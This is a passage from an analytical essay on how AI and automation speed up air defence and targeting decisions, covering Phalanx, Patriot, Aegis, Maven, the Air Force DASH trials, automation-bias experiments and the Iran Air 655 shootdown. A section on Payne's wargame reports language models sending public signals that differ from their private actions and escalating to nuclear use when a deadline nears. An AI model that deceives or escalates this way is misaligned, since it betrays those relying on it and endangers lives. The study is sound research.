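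Automating longer-range weapons also made sense because a crew that is quick enough for one missile can be much too slow when several arrive together. The US Navy began work on Aegis, the combat system of its cruisers and destroyers, because it expected many missiles to attack a group of ships almost simultaneously, according to CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, an event at a Washington think tank. Suppose four of the 300 m/s missiles in the example cross the horizon together and the crew handles them in turn, taking 20 seconds over each decision and making the last one after 80 seconds. The ship gets five shots at the first missile, four at the second, three at the third and two at the fourth, and its chance of stopping all four is 60%. If a computer made all four decisions within 10 seconds, the ship would get five shots at each missile and the chance would be 88%, provided that it had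 enough interceptors and could guide them all at once.

### What an operator can still stop

Most automated defences have at least a manual and an automatic mode, though "manual" is misleading. In manual mode, Phalanx's computer still searches for targets, tracks them, identifies threats and recommends firing, and the operator only fires the gun. Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, also detects and tracks targets itself in manual mode, but a person decides whether and when to launch. The operator of either system is in the loop in this mode.

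In semi-automatic operation, people let the machine handle some targets and keep others for themselves. An Aegis crew can do this with "doctrine statements", rules that specify in advance what the system should do about targets that meet certain conditions. A captain might, for example, allow the system to engage anything very fast and low that is heading for the ship, and require approval for everything else. The captain then makes the decision about the fast missile hours earlier, with time to think but without knowing what will be in the sky. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the system can track more than 100 targets. A crew could not consider that many one by one in a minute or two.

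In fully automatic mode, Phalanx does everything from searching for a missile to checking whether it has destroyed it. The operator is on the loop, able to override the system and break off the engagement. The Ship Self-Defense System, which coordinates the weapons of a single American ship, either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, selects among firing weapons, jamming the missile's radar and launching decoys. The training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes both options.

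A person has little time to veto an automatic system's first shot. Bode and Watts give a response time, from detection to engagement, of about six seconds for five close-in systems, including the Dutch-made Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, and nine to ten seconds for the S-400, a Russian system with a much longer range. These times are for automatic mode, and a person who wants to prevent the first shot has to notice the target, judge it and intervene before they run out. Robertson said that his crew on the Carney needed nine to 20 seconds, from start to finish, against ballistic missiles. They had to establish whether the missile was heading for them and within reach, and make sure that nobody was on deck. Against the 900 m/s missile in the example, a nine-second decision would have left them two shots and a 20-second decision one.

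Bode and Watts argue that the distinction between approving and vetoing can disappear at this speed. Even where the rules require approval, the operator in effect has a few seconds to object to what the machine is about to do, and they consider this kind of control close to meaningless. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, has been more lenient towards Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, because these operate within tight limits, fire at munitions rather than people and can be overridden. The override is a weak safeguard, because somebody has to use it within six seconds. The first two reasons are much better, because a gun that reaches only 1.5 km and fires only at fast objects coming towards the ship has few opportunities to hit the wrong thing.

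Patriot reaches much farther, and the choice of mode matters more for it. After Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Army restricted automatic fire. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes an Army manual that allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode. Crews may use either mode against ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars, and they typically use automatic mode. These rules fit the time available fairly well, since ballistic missiles arrive fastest, and they also have nobody on board. But the rules work only if the system classifies the target correctly, because an aircraft mistaken for one of these missiles can be engaged automatically.

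For this reason, the most useful human decision is often when to turn automatic fire on and off. Work says the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot exist for raids that would overwhelm the operators, and that crews can quickly take back control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. A commander can take minutes rather than seconds to decide when to switch modes, but a surprise attack may come while the system is still in manual mode.

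Active protection systems defend tanks and other vehicles by destroying rockets and missiles just before they hit. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away at 200 metres per second arrives in half a second, too fast for anyone to read a display, judge what it shows and press a button to veto the interception. The crew can only decide beforehand whether to have the system on, and they have to consider the soldiers walking beside the vehicle, because the interception takes place a few metres from them.

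### Where machine learning fits into the budget

None of these modes required machine learning. Phalanx fired by itself in 1980 because its designers had written rules for recognising a fast object on a collision course, and such rules still suit a weapon that deals with little else. Machine learning can help more at longer range, where crews spend much of their time identifying radar tracks. Work expected it to reduce mistaken identity in air defence, which would save seconds and spare airliners and friendly aircraft, but he also warned that AI was brittle in unexpected circumstances.

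If a classifier let the crew in the example identify the 900 m/s missile in 10 seconds instead of 30, they would have time for two shots instead of none. Cutting identification to 1 second would give them nine more seconds but no more shots, though they could use the time to check the classifier's answer.

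## How AI shortens the path from sensor data to a decision

A headquarters choosing targets across a whole country has to combine satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports, whereas a ship's crew under attack works mostly from one radar picture. Combining these sources can take longer than analysing them. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that brought AI into targeting. In an interview quoted in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, he said that people used to spend 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. These are round numbers, and Cukor was describing the problem his own programme set out to solve, but they suggest that much of the time that could be saved is spent gathering data.

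Project Maven began in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor for what is now the Maven Smart System. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users had doubled since January, from about 50,000 to more than 100,000.

### From data feed to strike

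Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher. The image arrives with data from many other sources. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 of them in 2024. Many sensors use their own data formats, and analysts used to view the data on separate systems, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different places. Maven shows the data on one map.

Computer-vision models, trained to recognise objects in images, then search the picture and draw a yellow box around the launcher. There are too many images for people to search them all. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day's images from its satellites. Some drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan went unwatched. When nobody would otherwise have looked at an image, the models make a detection possible rather than just speeding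 it up.

An analyst checks whether the box contains a launcher. If it does, the staff pin down its position, decide whether it is a lawful target and rank it against the others. Another algorithm proposes aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The request for approval goes up the chain of command in the same software. Once a commander approves, the user sends the order, watches the strike on a drone or satellite feed and files the damage assessment. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that these steps used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

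AI in the narrow sense does two of these jobs: finding possible targets and ranking weapons. Much of the rest of the time saved comes from ordinary software that keeps the data, the map and the approval request in one place. Checking and approving still take as long as people need, and the aircraft's flight time does not change.

Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that a targeting cell can now strike a target within minutes of detecting it, a process that once took hours. Unlike most claims about Maven, this one is about latency, but it is second-hand. Two decades ago, Predator drones armed with missiles could already strike some targets within minutes.

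### What language models add

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, came to Maven later. Anthropic's were the first from a leading AI company to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible responses. They can also take in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models and find patterns over time. For example, a vision model might label the same truck on 20 nights, and an analyst could ask in plain English which trucks keep returning to one shed.

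An anonymous official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. "Faster" probably means more targets per day, since Hvylya's headline describes a rise from 100 to 5,000 targets a day, and the two gains multiplied give the same fiftyfold increase.

Language models may save more time on paperwork. Maven includes a tool that helps staff look up the rules on which intelligence they may share with allies, a process that CSIS calls notoriously slow. CSIS thinks that automating even part of it could speed up sharing, though it does not report that this has happened. In a coalition like the one over Kosovo, where approving a target took two weeks on average, getting permissions a day sooner would help far more than reading an image a minute faster.

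### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The XVIII Airborne Corps reduced the staff it needed for targeting from 2,000 people to 20 in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that began with simulations and later used live rounds. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq, a cell reputed to be the most efficient in American military history.

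However, the 2003 cell worked in a real war, while the corps fired at practice targets. Probasco's study examines how the army and its contractors built the software. It draws on interviews and one development exercise that the researchers watched in June 2023, and it deliberately leaves out details of the system's use because the system is operational.

Even so, reducing staff by anything like this much would be valuable, because an army could run many such cells at once and 20 people are much easier to move and hide than 2,000. Army leaders now want units to reach a throughput of 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target.

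The soldiers' opinions of the software were mixed. Some disabled algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped, and once they worked with the developers to improve an algorithm that had done worse as the weather changed. General John Cogbill of the XVIII Airborne Corps gave Maven a "C" in 2024 and said that officials would welcome anything better, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. Cogbill still holds that "shortening kill chains is universally good", as Hvylya quotes him, but this is too strong, because cutting an hour to ten minutes gains nothing against a launcher that reaches shelter in six.

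### Timing people against software

The US Air Force has come closer to a controlled test with DASH, a series of trials that began in 2025. The Air Force divides command into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. DefenseScoop describes each of the 13 as leading into the next. In the trials, software companies get a week or two to build a tool for one of these decisions. Battle managers then work through simulated problems with and without the tool.

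DASH-1 focused on deciding which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something a sensor has found, according to AFCEA. Breaking Defense wrote that the Air Force reported the software made decisions seven times faster, with errors on a par with people's. But according to ExecutiveGov, the crews ran one scenario with their usual tools before running a similar one with the software. Practice may therefore account for some of the gain.

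In DASH-2, in July 2025, the task was to choose the best available weapons for a target. Staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action (worked-out options for using given forces against given targets) in about 16 minutes. The AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude gave these figures to reporters, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from them that the AI was 400 times faster. That figure combines two gains, since the software finished 120 times sooner and produced a little over three times as many options.

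Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the trials, gave a much lower figure. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that he said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. One of the battle managers recalled that the process took about ten minutes without AI, not 16 minutes. The Air Force has evidently measured the gain in more than one way, but even the lower figure is large.

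Claude also said that some of the AI's plans would not have worked because of subtle mistakes, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive. Henley, who works in public affairs for the wing involved, says the software was about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and fixing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Both accounts can be true, because people also make mistakes in their plans.

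However, looking for subtle mistakes takes time. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. If a battle manager needs a minute to check each option, checking ten takes ten minutes, which uses up most of the time saved over the 16-minute human plan. Checking only the three options that the software ranks highest would take three minutes, but the battle manager would then be relying on the software's ranking.

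In DASH-3, held in September 2025, participants had to build fuller plans that included supporting aircraft, refuelling and routes. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable.

Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems. Most participants knew air operations, but they also had to handle problems such as a drifting navy ship or a strange electromagnetic signal, and one had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had to absorb about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and under time pressure they forgot or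 misremembered parts. The company behind the 97 percent result had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. The experiment also compared the best of several tools with typical people. A staff doing familiar work with its usual data would presumably get more than half its plans right.

Weather, another weak point, caused trouble in DASH-2. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the tools could now handle weather.

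Ohlund said none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. That seems a fair description of what the trial showed, and a decent first draft in under a minute is useful.

Software can also take hours. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes a US Army prototype meant to plan an attack by a squad of about ten soldiers. It learns by trial and error in a simulated village, on a $4,000 to $5,000 desktop computer, and must relearn for each mission. Five versions took between 2.6 and 3.8 hours, within the six hours Corbett allowed, but none reached the ratio of enemy to friendly losses set for success, and in four the squad killed nobody. The DASH tools answered in seconds because their developers had done the time-consuming work in the weeks before.

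### One fast step among thirteen

Writing a course of action is only one of the 13 battle-management decisions, as Ohlund pointed out. A short formula gives the gain for the whole process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the step's share of the original time, and s is how many times faster the step has become. The term 1 − p is the time that stays the same, and p/s is the time the faster step now takes. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program.

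Suppose that each of the 13 decisions takes 16 minutes, so the whole process takes 208 minutes. Software then cuts one of them to eight seconds, as in DASH-2. With p = 1/13 and s = 120, the overall speed-up is 1.08, and the process still takes 192 minutes. The equal lengths are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Share of the original time | Step made 10 times faster | Step made 120 times faster | Step made instant |
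|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 13 equal steps (8%) | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 3 of 13 equal steps (23%) | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.3 | 10 |

Whether software makes a step ten times faster or 120 times faster hardly matters unless that step took up most of the time. By the same formula, if Cukor's percentages are right and gathering data took 97 percent of the time, gathering it ten times faster would make the work almost eight times faster overall. Instant analysis would save only 3 percent of the time.

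In May 2026 the Air Force tested several steps together in a trial called MASH, which linked tools from different companies. One tool identified possible actions against a target, the next matched weapons to those actions, and a third built the full plan. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). If the team worked on one tasking at a time, each took about ten minutes.

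The formula allows a fivefold gain only if the accelerated steps had taken at least 80 percent of the time. So either the other ten decisions took little of that hour, or Sochia was not counting them. This makes the assumption of 13 equal steps look too pessimistic for this kind of work. But the evidence is one officer's estimate, and the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data analysis was still under way. After another DASH trial that summer, Henley reported in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the kill chain was significantly faster, but gave no times.

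Faster planning speeds up the whole response by a smaller factor, because the flight takes just as long. If the aircraft in the Scud hunt needs 50 minutes to reach the launch site and tasking takes 55 minutes, it arrives 105 minutes after the launch, and Washburn's formula gives a 37% chance of finding the launcher. If software cuts tasking to ten minutes, the aircraft arrives after an hour and the chance rises to 55%. Tasking is then more than five times faster, but the whole response is only 1.75 times faster. That is still a substantial gain, about the same as the air force would get from a sensor that searched 75% more ground per hour.

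The bottleneck formula holds only if speeding up one step doesn't change how long the others take, and often it does. If faster planning produces ten options instead of three, review takes longer. But better plans may save time later because fewer come back for correction. Some steps also run on a timetable, so a staff that finishes early still has to wait for the daily meeting.

### A thousand targets in a day

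The war on Iran is the largest test of Maven so far, and its performance is usually measured by the number of targets. CSIS describes the opening day's total of more than 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not name an earlier campaign for comparison. The total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in range.

The pace did not last. Stanley said in September that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That works out at about 320 a day after the first day, a third of the opening rate. Something other than the software's speed was probably limiting the strikes by then, perhaps a shortage of munitions, aircraft or targets worth hitting. Stanley asked whether the supply chains could sustain such a campaign for months or years, and said the Pentagon was "not good at" understanding this.

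In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the White House by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. In November, by O'Connor's account, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Faster targeting is still useful against a launcher that appears for half an hour, but it can't do much for a force that has already hit nearly everything on its list.

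None of this shows that Maven failed. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their designers intended, and a slower campaign might have gone worse. But the number of targets struck doesn't measure whether the war went better, and it includes mistakes as well as successes. American forces hit a school in Minab on the first day, according to press reports citing US officials.

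Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Without checks, armed forces can't tell whether their AI tools are making things better or worse. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked at early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

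## What short deadlines do to judgement

Checking takes time, so people with little time check less or less carefully. How much this harms their decisions depends on what they believed beforehand and whether they saw the machine's answer before forming their own.

### Trading accuracy for time

Suppose an operator has to decide whether an aircraft on the radar is hostile or an airliner. Psychologists often describe such choices with an evidence-accumulation model, in which the operator keeps a running total. Each new fact, such as a turn or an unanswered radio call, moves the total up if it points to a hostile aircraft and down if it points to an airliner. The operator decides "hostile" when the total reaches an upper threshold, θ, and "airliner" when it reaches −θ. Linn and Lawley (2024), in *Hitting Probabilities for Fast Stochastic Search*, write the movement of the total, X, as

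dX = μ dt + √(2D) dW

The drift, μ, is the average rate at which evidence builds up. The last term is random noise, and D sets its strength. Because of the noise, the total sometimes reaches the wrong threshold. If it starts at zero and the drift points towards the truth, two standard formulas give the results:

chance of a correct decision = 1 / (1 + exp(−μθ/D))

average time to decide = (θ/μ) × tanh(μθ/2D)

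Lower thresholds make decisions faster and less accurate, which is known as the speed-accuracy trade-off.

It is convenient to measure the total as the logarithm of the odds. A total of 2.2 then means odds of nine to one, or 90% confidence, and μ and D are equal. If evidence builds up at 0.1 per second, an invented rate, the trade-off looks like this:

| Confidence required | Threshold | Average time to decide |
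|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.1 | 5 seconds |
| 90% | 2.2 | 18 seconds |
| 95% | 2.9 | 27 seconds |
| 99% | 4.6 | 45 seconds |

The last few points of accuracy take a long time to gain. Raising accuracy from 75% to 90% takes about 12 more seconds, and raising it from 95% to 99% takes more than 18.

The ship's crew who cut their decision time from 30 seconds to 10 gained two shots at a fast missile. If they did it by settling for less evidence, their accuracy would fall from about 96% to 82% under this model. But if a clearer radar picture gave them evidence three times as fast, they could decide in 10 seconds and still be right 96% of the time. A claim that software has made a decision faster is therefore hard to judge without knowing whether people settled for less evidence or got it sooner.

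How much evidence to demand depends on what delay costs. Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, worked this out for the NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If something seemed wrong while an engine was firing, the engineers had to choose quickly whether to continue, stop or send the fuel to another engine. Continuing could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. Horvitz and Barry calculate the expected value of an action A taken at time t as

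EU(A, t) = Σ p(H | E) × u(A, H, t)

where p(H | E) is the probability of each possible fault H given the evidence E, and u is the value of the result, which changes with delay. Showing an engineer another reading is worthwhile only if it might change the action, and only if the improvement outweighs the time spent reading. Suppose another screen of data would raise the chance of choosing correctly from 90% to 95%, but the delay would bring a 10% chance of losing the engine whatever the engineer chose. The overall chance of success would fall to about 86%, so the engineer should act without looking.

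### Quick decisions follow expectations

The operator in the radar example started with no opinion, which is unusual. A crew that has just heard a warning of an air attack starts with its total already some way towards "hostile". Linn and Lawley show that this starting point, x₀, dominates the earliest decisions. Among decisions reached by a very early time T, the share that goes against the initial leaning is approximately

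(θ − x₀)/(θ + x₀) × exp(−μθ/D) × exp(−θx₀/(DT))

As T shrinks, the last factor falls towards zero, and no fixed drift towards the far threshold, however strong, can make up for it. It takes time for evidence to move the total to the far threshold, but a little noise can push it over the near one.

Suppose the operator starts out 75% sure that the aircraft is hostile and will act at 90% confidence either way. The aircraft is in fact an airliner, and evidence builds up at the same rate as before. An exact calculation gives these results:

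| Time limit | Decisions reached by then | Correct decisions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 15% | 3% |
| 10 seconds | 31% | 27% |
| 20 seconds | 63% | 55% |
| None | 100% | 68% |

Nearly everyone who decides within five seconds gets it wrong, although the evidence points to an airliner throughout.

Linn and Lawley's result concerns people who happen to decide early without knowing there is a deadline. An operator who must answer when time runs out, and who chooses whichever side the evidence then favours, does better but has the same problem. In this example, the operator would be right 1% of the time after one second, 27% after five seconds and 67% after 20.

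It can still be rational to start with an expectation. If three quarters of the aircraft that look like this one are hostile, starting at 75% is correct, and the decisions the operator makes at 90% confidence will be right nine times in ten, whether they are quick or slow. A wrong expectation is dangerous because a short deadline leaves no time for evidence to correct it. The crew of the USS Vincennes had been expecting an attack when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

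The first people in a group to decide tend to be those who started with the strongest leaning. Linn and Lawley cite research suggesting that many quick deciders can sway the rest of the group, while a small number may make the others more cautious.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) treats a machine's recommendation as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust their view with effort. People in a hurry may stop adjusting sooner. If so, short deadlines should increase automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies.

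### Identifying aircraft with a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. After five practice rounds, each person had ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice, and the person could keep or change their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was described as having finished its testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

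People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Changing an answer was often right, so this figure is not a rate of automation bias. Many participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, since the average score in the five practice rounds was 2.65 correct answers, and guessing would have given 2.5.

People's willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell as their knowledge and experience of AI increased. Those with the least switched about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the machine. They contrast this overconfidence with algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when they have evidence that it is reliable.

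In the harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after advice from the AI. The design can't isolate the effect of the shorter deadline, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came after the easier ones, when people may have been tired or more used to the adviser.

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers much less often. The paper reports the rates as 14% against 23% in its summary tables and 6.5% against 11.6% in its discussion. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the ratio is similar in both.

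In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the AI, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, and civilians in 9%. In only the rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets' lower rate is more impressive because they probably had more chances to be misled. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and the cadets had been right far more often during practice (77% against 52%).

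Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, which they read as a sign of algorithm aversion. The figure is probably misleading. The AI was right in only about half of those rounds, so to reach 45%, people would have had to reject roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include everyone who had already given the right answer and kept it.

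The comparison is encouraging about military training, but it can't show that training caused the difference between the groups. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, knew more about AI and belonged to a selective institution. They also took it at a computer, for a small amount of course credit and in no physical danger. Both groups had the same time limits, so the comparison can't show the effect of a shorter deadline.

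### Experiments that vary the time available

Swaroop and colleagues varied how much time people had to decide. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for a series of sick aliens, using a list of symptoms and rules on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. A third group had no AI.

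About half of the 316 people in the main experiment saw two countdowns, one for the whole 20-minute session and another that recommended spending no more than 60 seconds on each alien. "Accuracy" is the average score, with one point for the best medicine and half a point for the inferior one.

| AI advice | Accuracy without and with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
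| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Shown with the puzzle | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Time pressure clearly made people who saw the AI's advice from the start more likely to follow it when it was poor. Yet their accuracy fell by only three points, compared with 15 for people who had no AI. This was partly because the AI gave poor advice on only 40% of the puzzles, and half of that advice still earned half a point. Relying on the AI was also a sensible way to save time on the other 60%. Overall, the AI reduced mistakes among people in a hurry.

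Under time pressure, people who saw the advice from the start also got through the puzzles much faster. The points they earned rose from about 0.6 a minute to nearly 1.1, while the points they lost doubled from about 0.2 a minute to 0.4. That trade-off might suit a clinic with a long queue and mild illnesses, but it would be terrible if each lost point meant an airliner shot down. Higher throughput brings more errors unless accuracy also rises, which matters when an officer must approve hundreds of targets proposed by software.

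People also differed in ways the averages don't show. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how often they followed poor advice. Those who rarely followed it scored better than either the AI or people working alone, even under time pressure, while the rest did no better than the AI. On hard puzzles under time pressure, making those who often followed poor advice answer before seeing the AI's suggestion raised their accuracy from 55% to 70%, although this comes from an exploratory analysis of part of the data.

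An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, gave a weaker result. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers, and the rate of following poor advice rose only from 51% to 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One reason may be that people who had worked under a timer kept hurrying after it disappeared. If this happens outside the laboratory, staff who spend all day on urgent targets may rush a decision even when they have plenty of time.

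Results for doctors are mixed too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists estimated a percentage from tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 67 of the 560 assessments with advice, the AI led them to change their estimate from one side of an important 25% cut-off to the other. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38. The rate of harmful changes was about 7% with or without time pressure, though the errors appeared larger under pressure. The study had too few cases to test this pattern statistically.

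Research in other fields does not settle whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) cites one study in which time limits increased people's reliance on automation and another in which they reduced it. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which giving people less time to look at a problem before their first answer did not consistently make them rely more on the AI. Giving them less time to revise that answer after seeing the AI's advice usually made them rely on it less.

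Short deadlines may keep people close to whatever answer they had first, which would explain much of this conflict. Under pressure, people relied more on the machine in the puzzles that showed its recommendation from the start, but more on their own judgement in Cao's experiment, where they answered first. The specialists, who also answered first, were no more likely to change a correct judgement under pressure. This explanation doesn't account for the people in the alien puzzles who followed poor advice slightly more under pressure even when they had answered first. Still, it suggests that the order in which a targeting system shows its evidence and its recommendation may matter as much as how long it gives people to decide.

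### Deadlines in a simulated nuclear crisis

Deadlines can change the behaviour of AI systems too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Of the 21 games, nine were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline after a stated number of turns.

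The deadline games reversed the ranking of the models:

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

(The table leaves out the three games in which a model played against a copy of itself.)

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it signalled and exercised restraint, and lost. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in every game. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to total victory on turn 11. In its written assessment, it interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

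GPT-5.2 also reached all-out nuclear war in two games, but only because random accidents in Payne's simulation replaced its moves with more extreme ones. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini 3 Flash made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

These deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time to think. The models went through the same steps of assessment and prediction on every turn, with or without a deadline. But a deadline meant there would be a last turn, and a player who is losing on that turn gains nothing from patience or a reputation for restraint, so a desperate gamble may be its best move. This is more like an ultimatum about to expire than a missile about to arrive, and it shows little about how well a model or a person judges evidence in ten seconds.

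The results also rest on few games. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against the other models and lost all four of its open-ended ones. If deadlines made no difference, the chance of all four falling among its six losses would be about 3%. That is fairly strong evidence of some difference, but Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival. Those scenarios may have encouraged escalation for reasons other than the deadlines.

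Models may also become harsher simply because a crisis goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 crisis simulations with older models and did not test deadlines. The models' average score for accepting civilian harm rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. But this can hardly explain Payne's result, because GPT-5.2 was more restrained in his open-ended games, which lasted about 22 turns on average, than in his deadline games, which lasted about 11.

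OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne's tournament, so his results are a poor guide to how their current systems would play. His advice on testing is more durable. Developers and armed forces should test models both in open-ended exercises and when they are losing near a known end point, because a model that seems restrained in the first case may behave quite differently in the second.

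## Shootdowns by crews with seconds or minutes to decide

After a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators usually reconstruct the last few minutes from recordings and testimony. Their reports are the best evidence of how people in real danger act when they have little time to decide, and they let us ask in each case whether another minute would have helped.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and flew towards the ship. Just over seven minutes after takeoff, the captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, turned the key that launched two missiles at the airliner. All 290 people on board died.

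The ship's Aegis system recorded the whole flight. For the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared the recordings with what the crew remembered. Distances are in nautical miles, and most times are to the nearest minute:

| Time since detection | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or did |
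|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 47 miles away at 900 feet, civilian code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as for any flight from Iran |
| 3 min | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code | An operator reported a military code and an F-14 fighter |
| 4 min | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
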